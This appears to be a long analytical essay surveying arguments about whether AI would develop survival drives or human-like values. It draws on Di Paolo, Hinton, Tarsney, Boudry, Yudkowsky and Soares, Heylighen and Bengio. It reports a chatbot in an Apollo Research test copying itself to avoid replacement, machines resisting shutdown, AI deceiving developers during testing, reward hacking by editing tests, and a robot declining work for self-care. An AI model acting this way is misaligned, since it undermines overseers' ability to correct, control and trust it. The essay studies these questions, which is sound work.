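In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (April 2026), Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque foundation Ikerbasque, argues that a system can care about its survival only if it has to work to keep existing.

Di Paolo belongs to the enactive approach, a school of research that traces thinking back to the way living things maintain themselves. In 2005 he noticed a tension in the idea of autopoiesis. A cell has to let in matter and energy to rebuild itself, but it also has to close itself off to remain distinct from its surroundings. It cannot do both completely, so it has to regulate what passes through its membrane according to its own condition and what is outside. In doing this, it treats some things as helpful and others as harmful.

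A machine that cared about surviving would therefore need a body, which for Di Paolo means a system whose parts depend on one another and on exchanges with the outside world, so that the whole could fail. A chatbot has nothing like this at stake, because giving a wrong answer leaves its network unchanged. Di Paolo doesn't rule out a machine with the right kind of body, but he expects that it would put its own existence ahead of its users' requests and might turn down risky work.

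People sometimes die for their children or for a cause, so a creature whose existence is at stake can still care about something else more than its own survival. Di Paolo could accept this, since his claim is about how caring arises, and caring might later extend to other things. Showing that caring could arise in no other way is harder. Animals are the only clear examples of things that care, and every animal has a metabolism, a body that can fail and an evolutionary history, so nobody can tell from animals alone which of these features is necessary.

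### Survival as a means to something else

The AI researcher and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton thinks a machine could acquire the goal of survival without evolving and without anyone giving it that goal. He told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set its own subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it.

Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro developed this idea, which is called instrumental convergence. A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stay on, because it can't deliver the coffee if someone switches it off on the way. The same is true if its goal is to weed a garden or forecast the weather. With any of these goals, it also has reason to gain money and information and to prevent anyone from changing the goal. If Hinton is right, the unstated premise of the evolutionary argument is false.

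Di Paolo's theory implies that survival cannot be a mere subgoal, because a system that cared about anything would first care about existing. But he and Hinton may be talking about different things. A courier who didn't mind dying might still look both ways before crossing a road, because he couldn't deliver his parcels if he were killed. Hinton's argument requires only that a machine would protect itself in this way, even if Di Paolo is right that it wouldn't care about its life.

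The difference would show once the machine had finished its work. A machine that wanted to survive only until it had delivered a parcel would have no reason to resist being switched off afterwards. But some goals, such as keeping a road clear of snow, are never finished, and a machine with such a goal would always have a reason to stay on.

In a lecture in July 2025, Hinton described a chatbot that learned it would be replaced and copied itself to another server, and he concluded that such systems want to survive as we do. According to Quanta Magazine, which consulted the transcripts of the experiment, the testing organisation Apollo Research had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs. The researchers had also given it an invented company email that announced the replacement and described how the chatbot might copy itself. This makes the experiment poor evidence of a spontaneous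 will to live. It fits Hinton's argument about subgoals better, since staying in operation was a way to carry out the instruction to promote renewable energy. But the researchers arranged the scenario so heavily that it shows little about what the chatbot would have done otherwise.

### Is seeking power the default?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney examines how far the argument for instrumental convergence holds. He supposes we know only that an agent prefers some outcomes to others and always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value it places on the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. He represents our ignorance of its preferences by drawing them at random, without favouring any outcome in advance.

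On Tarsney's simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers every choice the other offers and some further ones. Suppose a garden robot can keep a plot as lawn, plant vegetables on it or pave it. If the owner switches the robot off, the plot will remain a lawn. If the robot's preferences are random and it never values two outcomes equally, there is a 1/3 chance that it likes the lawn best and so is indifferent to staying on. In the other 2/3 of cases it prefers to stay on. If it tosses a coin when it is indifferent, it chooses to stay on with probability 2/3 + (1/2 × 1/3) = 5/6. Tarsney proves that an agent with random preferences is always more likely than not to choose the position with more power in this sense. How much more likely depends on further assumptions about its preferences.

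Now suppose that if the owner switches the robot off, she will roll a die to choose between lawn, vegetables and paving. If the robot stays on, it can guarantee the option it most prefers. Unless it ranks all three equally, it will prefer to stay on and will accept a small enough risk to do so.

Most real choices are less simple, because they open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals will probably choose. For example, an agent might have to choose between two positions when there are four possible outcomes. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that hates one outcome and is equally happy with the rest will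 choose the first position, where it can rule out the one it hates. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent between the others will choose the second, where its chance of success is 1/2 instead of 1/3.

Tarsney wrote partly in response to two sceptics. Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them, and warns that some definitions of power guarantee that it is useful. Thorstad examined earlier mathematical results about machines that seek power and found that they gave little support to fears of catastrophe. Tarsney himself thinks the idea of convergence may predict little about machines that operate among many strong rivals, as people do, where pursuing power uses up resources and is risky. He thinks it predicts more about a machine with a good chance of gaining almost complete power, since such power would serve nearly any goal.

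His results also depend on treating an agent's goals as unknown, and he does not claim that engineers will produce random goals. If they reliably trained machines to dislike power, or to value being switched off on request, the calculation for the garden robot would no longer apply.

### Mitchell's and Boudry's answers to Hinton

Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that Hinton's argument rests on a mistaken assumption about how intelligence works. If you ask someone to get you a cup of coffee, she said, they don't try to gather all the resources in the world or make sure nobody can stop them. She thinks the single-minded machine of these stories resembles a large corporation, a comparison she takes from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang.

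Mitchell's example counts against the extreme version of the argument. The person fetching the coffee will still step out of the way of a car, and would object if someone locked them in the kitchen. They probably go no further because they also want to keep their friends, save their money and be home for dinner. Heylighen similarly describes human values as many competing concerns that restrain one another, and he adds that no machine could compute a way to remove every obstacle. But if people behave moderately because they have many values, a machine with only one might not. Mitchell's example may therefore be a better argument for giving machines human-like values than for expecting intelligence to make them moderate.

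Boudry answers in Human Progress that designers should give machines conditional goals, such as doing something only while they are running and always subject to further instructions. Being off would not count as a failure for a machine with that goal. He points out that no chess program resists being switched off just before checkmate, although it can't win without electricity.

The chess program is weak evidence because Hinton is talking about agents that understand their own situation, and the program has no information about its power supply and could not plan to protect it. Conditional goals are a more promising answer, but they require designers to control exactly which goal a machine has. Designers have to train a goal into a neural network and then check whether they succeeded, whereas they can write a chess program's goal down.

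### Natural selection or domestication?

The second premise, that AI systems have no evolutionary history like ours, may not remain true. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition between companies and countries is already subjecting AI to natural selection. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection occurs when the members of a population differ, some survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Hendrycks argued that AI meets these conditions because systems differ, some succeed while others disappear, and developers copy features of the successful ones into new models. He expects this process to make AI systems selfish, since natural selection usually produces selfish creatures.

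In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders decide which dogs have puppies. Many breeds are nevertheless meek and obedient, because people often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using one definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI and a narrower one to predict selfishness. Only blind selection, in which nobody with foresight does the choosing, reliably favours selfishness.

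Boudry and Friederich classify populations by who controls reproduction. Cows are domesticated because humans decide which ones breed, while house cats are incompletely domesticated at best because most choose their own mates. By this standard, AI systems were still domesticated when they wrote, since people decided which models to develop, copy and release. AI development also differs from ordinary evolution in that engineers borrow ideas from rival systems and redesign whole systems at once, whereas animals inherit most of their traits from their parents and change by small steps.

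Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could select machines for their ability to kill. Companies might also produce selfish machines that none of them wanted, because each was afraid of falling behind. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation became much safer even though airlines competed fiercely. Passengers cared about safety, governments regulated it, and safety failures could cost an airline heavily. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures that contributed to the company's bankruptcy.

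Boudry and Friederich admit that AI has more uses than an aeroplane and is harder to understand. They note that people bred plants and animals for thousands of years without understanding genes, and sometimes produced harmful results, such as poisonous potatoes. In their view, such ignorance makes mistakes more likely but does not turn human selection into the blind kind that favours selfishness.

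But breeders can select only for what they can observe. Boudry and Friederich quote Charles Darwin's remark that man can act "only on external and visible characters". A dog cannot easily pretend to be gentle for its whole life, but an AI system that understood how its developers chose between models might behave well during testing and differently afterwards. Boudry and Friederich reply that a machine would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so the possibility of deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good answer to Hendrycks but a weaker one to Hinton, because a machine with an entirely unselfish goal might also deceive its developers if it expected them to change that goal.

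If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision, which Boudry and Friederich call "going feral", they would expect much of what Hendrycks fears. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from the environment. They think AI capable of evolving may emerge soon. It could change faster than animals do because, according to the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, such systems could pass on what they had learned and improve their own design without waiting for lucky mutations.

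Heylighen shares this worry, although he dismisses most other fears of AI takeover. He says that if agents needed electricity to copy themselves, those best at getting it would spread and might come to compete with people for it. He advises against giving AI agents the power to replicate, and Boudry thinks governments should probably ban self-replicating AI. The evolutionary argument is therefore reassuring only while its second premise holds.

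### Strange values instead of none

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that human values come from our evolutionary history, but they don't find this reassuring. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a different history would have produced different values, and that AI has had a very different history.

Yudkowsky and Soares use empathy as their main example. You may wince when you see someone drop a rock on their toe. They guess that our ancestors needed to predict which companions were friends and which were about to betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but each ancestor had a brain much like the others and could use it as a model by imagining being in a companion's place. The imagined feelings were not fully separate from the ancestor's own, so the ancestor felt some of the companion's pain.

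An AI system cannot take this shortcut because it doesn't begin with a human-like brain or body. It has to learn about people as something unlike itself, and it might learn to predict our pain very accurately without feeling any discomfort.

Yudkowsky and Soares think friendship grew out of the need for allies, and that humans came to care about strangers partly because our ancestors were not clever enough for more exact ways of deciding whom to care about. Aliens who were better at mathematics when they began to live in groups might have developed instincts to care about relatives in proportion to shared ancestry, and not at all about anyone else. Accidents of culture also shaped human values. Yudkowsky and Soares believe Christian teaching about the equality of souls helped end most slavery, and they are not confident that people would have reached the same moral view without some such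 belief.

Yudkowsky and Soares say their story about empathy is a guess, and they expect the truth to be more complicated. But their argument depends only on the claim that human kindness arose from circumstances that AI training does not reproduce. Heylighen would object that language models learn from an enormous record of human kindness. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably answer that learning to predict kind people is different from being kind.

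They also compare human values to the blood in an arm. A robot arm works well with metal and electricity, though someone who knew only living arms might think that every arm needed blood. They think a mind could likewise use explicit reasoning for many things that humans do by instinct. If that is right, a superintelligence would not need human-like values to be capable. But a robot arm still needs a supply of energy. Similarly, if curiosity does some necessary job in a human mind, an artificial mind might need something else to do that job, and the replacement might closely resemble curiosity.

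Yudkowsky and Soares's argument gives better support for the claim that an AI would lack our values than for the claim that it would have strong values of its own. Zador and LeCun could accept their whole account of empathy and still expect a machine to want only what its makers asked for. To rule this out, Yudkowsky and Soares need a further claim about how training works. In this essay they say only briefly that an AI would take its own indirect route to whatever goals it ended up with.

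### What to build in and what to leave out

LeCun and Hinton both accept that machines lack the instincts that evolution gave animals, but they recommend different things. Zador and LeCun argue that robots will remain under human command because they lack a survival instinct. They would rather people worried about weapons, lost jobs and inequality, and warn that if robot armies ever fight a war, "we will have only ourselves to blame".

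Hinton thinks that machines will derive the goal of survival anyway, and that the important instinct they lack is care for others. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed that developers build something like maternal instincts into AI. He said that a mother and her baby are the only model we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one.

Hinton and LeCun make different recommendations because they disagree about the evolutionary argument's unstated premise that dangerous drives can come only from evolution or design. LeCun relies on this premise, which implies that developers can avoid such drives by leaving them out. Hinton rejects it, and if capable machines will arrive at such drives by reasoning, developers need to add something to counteract them. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone yet knows how to make a machine reliably want the right things,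 and conclude that people should not rush into building superintelligence.

The maternal machine Hinton proposes would still have an instrumental reason to resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because a mother has to stay alive to look after her child. It would probably also object to attempts to make it stop caring. Boudry instead wants a machine that is indifferent when authorised people shut it down. A designer who wanted both would have to build a machine that cared about people enough to protect them but still let them switch it off, even when it believed they were making a mistake.

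## Theoretical arguments that values help or hinder problem solving

Giving a machine preferences, whether for people's welfare or for its own survival, affects how well it solves problems. Some researchers argue that a machine without values could not solve real problems, because it would have no basis for choosing what to pay attention to. Others argue that values make a machine less capable by ruling out solutions or diverting it from its work.

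### The frame problem

The argument that values help begins with a difficulty that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, when AI researchers were trying to express common sense in formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with a red object in a house. One rule gives an object's new colour after someone paints it, and another gives its new position after someone moves it. Someone paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden. A person would conclude that the object in the garden is blue, but the rules imply only that it is in the garden, because they don't exclude the possibility that moving it changed its colour.

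The programmer can add a rule that moving an object doesn't change its colour, and another that painting it doesn't change its position. But she needs such a rule for nearly every pair of an action and a property. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, she would have to write almost 100,000 rules about what doesn't change.

Researchers wanted a single rule that everything stays the same unless there is evidence that it changed. This rule has endless exceptions, such as moving an object into a pot of paint, which changes its color. Classical logic cannot express such a rule, because in classical logic a new fact can never cancel an earlier conclusion. Researchers eventually developed other logics that allow for exceptions and more or less solve this version of the frame problem.

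Philosophers took up the wider question of how a reasoner picks out the few facts that matter without checking all the others. Suppose a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. The cup has moved, and so has any spoon in it, but the teapot's location and the room's temperature haven't changed. The robot could check every fact in its memory, but if it knew as much as a person, it would have to check an enormous number of facts each time it moved an arm.

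An AI that has taken a cup from a cupboard could consider only the relevant facts, but which facts are relevant depends on what it is doing. It needs to know that it can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that it can now wipe the shelf where the cup stood if it is cleaning the cupboard. The philosopher Jerry Fodor compared this difficulty to Hamlet's problem of "when to stop thinking".

Values look like a solution, because a creature that cares about something has a reason to notice some things and ignore the rest.

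### Dreyfus on human needs

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people avoid the frame problem because they have needs. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he claimed that our tasks already organise the world as we experience it, and that these tasks serve goals that come from bodily and social needs. On this view, a hungry cook doesn't first see neutral objects and then work out which will cut bread.

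Dreyfus argues that a machine given a list of objectives and their priorities would have to consult it at set intervals to choose its next step, whereas a person's concern for a goal affects what she notices all the time. He also thinks that rules about relevance lead to a regress. For example, how much a knife matters depends on whether the setting is a kitchen, an operating theatre or a fight. To recognise the setting, the machine would have to know which of its features were relevant, and for that it would have to recognise some broader setting.

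Dreyfus takes part of his argument from Satosi Watanabe, a scientist who worked on pattern recognition. Watanabe claimed that people have values while machines only have objectives. He supported this with the result that any two objects have the same number of properties in common, if anything that picks out a group of objects counts as a property. Among a cup, a teapot and a hammer, for example, the cup and the teapot share two properties: one that only they have, and one that all three have. The cup and the hammer also share two, and so do the teapot and the hammer. The cup seems more like the teapot only because we care more about some properties, such as being useful for making tea, than about others.

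Watanabe's result suggests that a mind needs some ranking of properties before it can sort objects into kinds, but the ranking need not be the one humans use. A machine that sorts scrap could reasonably group a steel teapot with a hammer rather than with a china cup.

Dreyfus disliked the word "values" because it suggests a table that someone could write down and program. He thought people often don't know what they need until they find it. For example, a man who falls in love comes to need a particular woman he did not need before, and everything in his world takes on a different significance.

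Dreyfus returned to the subject in *Philosophical Psychology* in 2007, with the example of betting on a horse race. Bettors usually consider a horse's age, past performance, jockey and competitors, but occasionally the decisive fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. People can recognise that such a fact matters when they come across it, though nobody could list all such facts in advance. Dreyfus thought that research on how a rabbit's brain responds to smells might explain this ability. But he concluded that a machine would also need a detailed model of a body like ours, with our needs, pleasures, pains and cultural background, before things could matter to it as they matter to us, and he saw no chance of anyone building such a model.

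If Dreyfus was right, a machine could not act intelligently in our world without human-like values. His forecasting record is a reason for caution, since in 1972 he thought further significant progress in AI "extremely unlikely". He was criticising programs that stored facts as separate sentences and applied rules to them, and researchers later turned to other methods. But those methods produced language models, which have no bodies and have never been hungry, yet can explain why an allergy might make a horse lose a race.

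### Mitchell on emotions and biases

Mitchell focuses on emotions and biases more than bodily needs. She suggests that human intelligence evolved largely to let us live in groups, and that our apparent defects may be what make us "generally intelligent social beings rather than narrow savants". For example, someone who dreads embarrassing her colleagues may not waste time on plans they would refuse to carry out.

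In her 2019 essay, Mitchell takes up a question from Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* about whether a thinking computer will be able to add fast. Hofstadter answered "perhaps not". Our brains do elaborate calculations, but we can't feed numbers directly into our neurons to add up a grocery bill, and Hofstadter thought a mind with access to all that activity would be overwhelmed. Mitchell infers that an intelligent machine would probably also lack direct access to its own fast circuits, so it might not combine human flexibility with a computer's speed and precision.

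This objection to superintelligence seems weak to me, because a person who adds slowly can use a calculator, and so could a thinking machine.

An anecdote in Mitchell's Quanta Magazine column supports her better. A programmer wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture, so he connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions with the front bumper. The vacuum cleaner learned to always drive backwards, which scored well on the reward he had specified but didn't stop it from hitting furniture.

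A machine that cared about his furniture would not have done this, but one that only knew what he cared about and aimed to satisfy him might have avoided the mistake too. The anecdote shows that solving people's problems often requires knowing their values, which is different from sharing them.

Mitchell also claims in the column that nothing in current psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a superintelligence without goals or values of its own. Even if she is right about people, their emotions and intelligence might be inseparable because of how brains evolved, not because solving problems requires emotions.

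### Heylighen on relevance and language models

Heylighen applies the frame problem to language models. If an answer is 500 words long and the model chooses each word from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000<sup>500</sup>, or 10<sup>2000</sup>, possible answers. He considers this a low estimate, since models commonly distinguish ten times as many tokens (words or pieces of words), which would raise the total to 10<sup>2500</sup>. No computer could compare them all, even if it used every particle in the universe.

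A language model estimates how probable each possible next word is, picks one of the more probable ones, and repeats the process. In Heylighen's example, this requires 500 × 10,000 estimates, or 5 million, which a computer can easily manage. To make them, the model uses a mechanism called attention, which gives more weight to the earlier words that are most useful for predicting the next one.

Heylighen thinks that human values help with this. The people who wrote the model's training texts mostly wrote what they expected readers to find sensible and acceptable. By learning which continuations are plausible, the model also learns what people approve of. For example, it will almost certainly not complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" with "a type of motor sport".

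He also imagines asking a very intelligent language model to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible. He says that even if the model knew how to turn living tissue into paperclips, it would never suggest using people as raw material, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, since they learn what is true and what is good together.

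He also argues that forcing a machine to judge everything by one goal would bring back the frame problem. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have to consider everything that could interfere with production, from termites to sunspots. If it replaced wooden parts with metal ones because of the termites, it would then have to consider rust.

### Does relevance have to come from human values?

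As Heylighen says, no machine can search every possibility, and no successful system works that way. A chess engine has a single final goal, cannot follow every line of play to the end, and still plays far better than any human. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the physicist David Deutsch (2019) attributes every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 to narrowing the search further to moves likely to lead to the program's goal. None of this required human values, and AlphaGo Zero even learned to play Go without human games to imitate.

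Heylighen's account of evolution also counts against his claim about single goals. He thinks natural selection, which favours only survival and reproduction, gave animals a huge variety of feelings and instincts that help them recognize what matters. Training for a single goal could similarly give a machine thousands of useful habits. A paperclip-maker might learn to check for rust, as a chess engine learns to protect its king, without working out each time how doing so serves its final goal.

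Heylighen could reply that running a factory, unlike playing chess, is not a well-structured problem. He cites early indications that AI agents still do significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions. This is a fair reply for now, but those results do not show that the agents do worse because they lack values.

His description of language models is also incomplete, because developers no longer train them only to continue human text and please human raters. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls reinforcement learning a standard way of training AI to perform novel tasks. A developer can have a model attempt a mathematical problem many times, check the answers automatically, and strengthen whatever led to the correct ones, even if no person would have approached the problem that way. A model trained like this learns what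 is relevant partly from results.

Training a model on results can also pull it away from the values in the texts it learned from. Heylighen himself describes reward hacking, in which a system finds a loophole that earns reward without doing what its designer wanted. For example, a program meant to repair software might instead change the test that detects the fault. The training would reward this, even though most human authors would call it cheating.

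The texts contain many values that most people reject. Crime novels are full of plans for murder, though Heylighen thinks the texts are very unlikely to include them. A model that predicts text well has to be able to continue a crime novel, so it learns about the murderer's values as well as the detective's. Learning from human writing may well make decent answers the most common ones, as Heylighen says, but what the model learns about relevance doesn't depend on whether its own values are decent.

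The frame problem is a good reason to think that an intelligent system needs *some* preferences to direct its attention, but a much weaker reason to think that those preferences must resemble human ones.

### Constraints and limited search

The simplest argument that values hinder problem solving is that a constraint can only remove options. Let *A* be the set of all plans, *P* the set of plans that an agent's values permit, and *u*(*x*) a measure of how well plan *x* achieves the goal. Since every plan in *P* is also in *A*,

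max<sub>x∈P</sub> *u*(*x*) ≤ max<sub>x∈A</sub> *u*(*x*)

The best plan that an AI's values permit is never better than the best plan overall. For example, a driver's fastest route to the harbour takes 30 minutes by motorway. If he refuses to use motorways, his best time rises to 55 minutes. Refusing to use cliff roads leaves it at 30, and no refusal can bring it lower.

The inequality assumes that the agent's values don't affect how others treat it. A merchant who would never cheat has fewer options in each sale than one who would, but people who know this about her may offer her deals they would never offer a cheat. In that case, her honesty adds plans to *A* while removing some from *P*. Someone working alone on a theorem doesn't get this benefit.

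The argument also applies only to the best plan that exists, and an agent with limited time may never find it. As an invented example, suppose that 10 of 1,000 possible plans are good, and the agent has time to try 20 picked at random, with repeats allowed. Each try has a 1 per cent chance of success, so the agent has about an 18 per cent chance (1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>) of finding at least one good plan.

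Now suppose the searcher's values rule out 800 plans before it starts. The result depends on how many of the 10 good plans are among the 200 that remain.

| Plans that remain | Good plans among them | Chance of success per try | Chance of success in 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (no values) | 10 | 1% | 18% |
| 200 | 8 | 4% | 56% |
| 200 | 2 | 1% | 18% |
| 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 10% |

If the values remove 2 of the 10 good plans, the searcher still does about three times as well as it would without them. If they remove 8, they make no difference, because they have removed the same proportion of good plans as of bad ones. If they remove 9, the searcher does worse. Values therefore help a limited searcher when they remove a smaller proportion of the good plans than of the bad ones.

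More searching power makes the benefit smaller. With 200 tries instead of 20, the searcher without values succeeds 87 per cent of the time, the one whose values keep 8 good plans more than 99.9 per cent, and the one whose values keep only 1 good plan 63 per cent. So for a problem small enough to search thoroughly, a superintelligence would gain little from good values and could still lose something from bad ones. Most real problems are far too large to search this thoroughly, as Heylighen's calculation shows, so even a superintelligence would need some way to rule out bad plans in advance.

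Human values probably rule out bad plans more reliably for some problems than for others. Someone who dislikes humiliating people will avoid many bad ways to settle a quarrel. Such feelings developed in groups where people had to get along, so there is less reason to expect them to help choose a molecule for a battery. A machine could also learn from experience which plans tend to fail, and this would have the same effect as a value that ruled them out.

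### Deutsch on imposed goals

Deutsch objects to imposed goals because he thinks a general intelligence has to be able to change its goals. He also thinks rewards imposed from outside would be "poison" to it, as they are to creative thought in people.

David Deutsch says that a general intelligence could learn to win at chess, but it could also choose the most interesting move instead of the winning one, or invent a new game. A chess engine can't have such ideas, and he says it plays well because its programmers have excluded them. This works when the goal is fixed, but Deutsch thinks that new knowledge comes from guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses. In his view, goals are also ideas, which people invent and improve while looking for an answer. He therefore wants developers to stop training programs to meet predefined, testable objectives.

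Deutsch's main evidence comes from prehistory. He believes that our ancestors were capable of creative thought for hundreds of thousands of years but invented almost nothing in that time. He blames cultures that used reward and punishment to make children dread anything new. He expects an AI project that made the same mistake to stagnate rather than produce an AI that turns the planet into paperclips, because a mind with a single obsession would be bad at overcoming unforeseen difficulties.

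Nobody knows how prehistoric parents treated curious children, so this is a guess. Another possible explanation is that populations were small, so few people had new ideas and few others could spread them. Deutsch accepts that population matters but doubts that it has ever been the biggest factor, since ancient Athens achieved so much more than the rest of the world at the time.

People can also find creative solutions to problems they didn't choose, as engineers did when they helped bring the damaged Apollo 13 spacecraft home in 1970. If Deutsch answered that the engineers had made the goal their own, his objection would be to goals that an agent cannot question, and a machine with a fixed goal might still be free to question everything else.

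Deutsch's views also give little support to the idea that intelligence works best without values. He compares making a general intelligence to raising a child and thinks it would need morality, membership of a culture and full "human" rights. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking is primarily "about choosing motivations". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked whether a future model that solved quantum gravity would convince him. Deutsch agreed it would, if it could also explain why it had picked that problem and how it had found the solution.

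### A robot that looks after itself

In Di Paolo's account, a system cares only if its own existence is at stake, which implies that a machine with values of its own might be less useful. He told Quanta Magazine to imagine a robot whose skills weaken when it doesn't practise them. Practice can make it overheat, so it has to balance its skills against its temperature and energy supply. If someone asked this robot for help, it might say that the job could wait until tomorrow. When Di Paolo taught at the University of Sussex, he warned his students that a truly autonomous robot would probably refuse to go to Mars and suggest that they go instead.

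Such a robot would be worse at solving its owner's problems, at least on a hot afternoon, but it might be better at solving its own. Its caution would sometimes benefit the owner too. If a less careful robot accepted every job and had a 10 per cent chance of burning out each time, it would have only a 12 per cent chance of getting through 20 jobs. An owner would prefer the careless robot for one urgent repair but the careful one for years of help.

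The owner could also get this benefit without making the robot care about its existence. Many machines switch themselves off when they reach a temperature the designer has chosen. A robot that set its own limits might choose better ones in situations the designer had not foreseen, but it might also choose them for its own benefit.

### A model of the world without drives

Jeff Hawkins, who co-founded the brain research company Numenta, thinks intelligence and human drives come from different parts of the brain. In Guy Kawasaki's interview *Jeff Hawkins*, he attributes emotions and basic behaviours to older parts, and intelligence to the neocortex. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Intelligent Machines Need to Learn From the Neocortex*, the neocortex knows almost nothing at birth and learns about the world from experience. If Hawkins is right, engineers could copy what the neocortex does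 and leave out hunger, anger and ambition.

On Numenta's podcast he says that intelligence is "only as good as the model that you build". He gives the example of people who believe the Earth is flat. They try very hard to fit new facts into this belief, because otherwise they would have to rebuild their whole picture of the world, which is disconcerting. A machine that felt no such discomfort might give up a bad theory sooner.

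But in every living mammal, the neocortex is connected to the older parts of the brain, which affect where the animal goes and what it looks at. The anatomy therefore doesn't show that a neocortex could learn as much by itself. Anyone who builds a model of the world also has to decide what to include. A learner mapping Paris that cared only about accuracy might spend all its time counting paving stones.

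*A new theory of intelligence*, a review of Hawkins's book *A Thousand Brains*, quotes his claim that machines will not have human-like emotions and drives "unless we purposely put them there". Citing Stuart Russell and others, the review responds that an intelligent machine with no goals would be rather pointless, and that instrumental convergence would apply to a machine with any goal. Hawkins might reply that a machine without goals could still be useful, just as a map is useful without having a destination.

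Bengio and colleagues propose a machine called Scientist AI that would be useful in this way. It is meant to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data. The other would answer questions by estimating how probable each answer is, taking into account its uncertainty about the theories.

For example, a doctor might ask whether a drug will help a patient. Suppose the system gives a probability of 0.7 to a theory that the drug works 90 per cent of the time, and 0.3 to a theory that it works 20 per cent of the time. Its answer would be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, or 69 per cent. The doctor and the patient would then decide whether that chance was good enough.

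Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI to supervise AI agents, which plan and act by themselves. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. People would supply the values by deciding what counts as harm and how much risk to accept.

A machine that only makes predictions can still affect the world. A forecast that a candidate will win an election, for example, may change how people vote. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the machine for predictions about an imaginary world in which it does not exist or has no influence. They would also train it towards a fixed objective that doesn't depend on what happens when people use its answers, so that training would not reward it for influencing them.

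Scientist AI is a research plan, so it is not yet evidence that a machine without its own goals would be as capable as an agent. Bengio and colleagues argue that it could propose hypotheses and design good experiments, but they accept that many human tasks require agency, the ability to change the world to achieve goals. It would also have a value in the broad sense, since it would rank explanations by probability, but it would not need to care about the patients.

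### Do long tasks require wanting?

Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that anyone could build a machine that solves long, difficult problems without behaving as if it wants anything. They are describing the machine's behavior rather than its feelings.

Suppose a company asks a machine to develop a new medicine, which will take several years. Its first plan will soon be out of date because a supplier closes, a test gives confusing results, or a promising molecule turns out to damage the liver. The machine will finish only if it notices each setback, finds a way around it and keeps working. Anyone who watched it do this for years would say it wanted to make the medicine. If Soares and Yudkowsky are right, developers who train machines to succeed at such jobs will also train them to be persistent, whether they mean to or not.

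The company could instead use Scientist AI and have its staff provide the persistence by asking it what to try after each setback. This might work well, but it would be slower, and competitors might not want to wait. If the company wrote a short program that repeatedly asked Scientist AI what to do next, carried out the answer and reported the result, it would have built an agent from a machine that had no goals. Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting how far ahead an agent can plan as one way to make it safer. Such a limit would probably also make the agent worse at developing medicines, which supports Soares and Yudkowsky's claim that ability at long tasks and goal-directed behaviour go together.

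The argument does not show that a superintelligent AI would need human-like values. The AI could work on a medicine for years without caring whether anyone recovered. Nor does the argument show that the AI would have goals beyond its assignment. It could pursue a goal its users had set, however stubbornly, and stop when it had finished.

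## Evidence from brain injury, human decisions and comparisons with apes

Brain injuries sometimes weaken a person's emotions or motivation but leave most other abilities intact. Neurologists can study these patients to see how well people solve problems with less emotion or motivation.

### Elliot

The best-known patient is a man whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio called Elliot in his book *Descartes' Error* (1994) and whom medical papers call EVR. He was happily married, had two children and was a leader in his community, according to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* At 35 he had a tumour at the base of his frontal lobes, according to *Opening the “Black Box”*. Surgeons removed it, but he was left with damage to both lobes, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle part of the front of the brain.

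Elliot's basic intellectual abilities seemed unharmed, but his personality changed profoundly and he lost his respect for social conventions. He also had great trouble making decisions. *Economic and social values in the brain* reports that he could take hours to decide where to eat, because he discussed each restaurant's seating plan and the details of its menu. According to *Emotion-based learning*, other patients with similar injuries and normal intelligence often enter one bad business deal or relationship after another, and many lose their careers and money.

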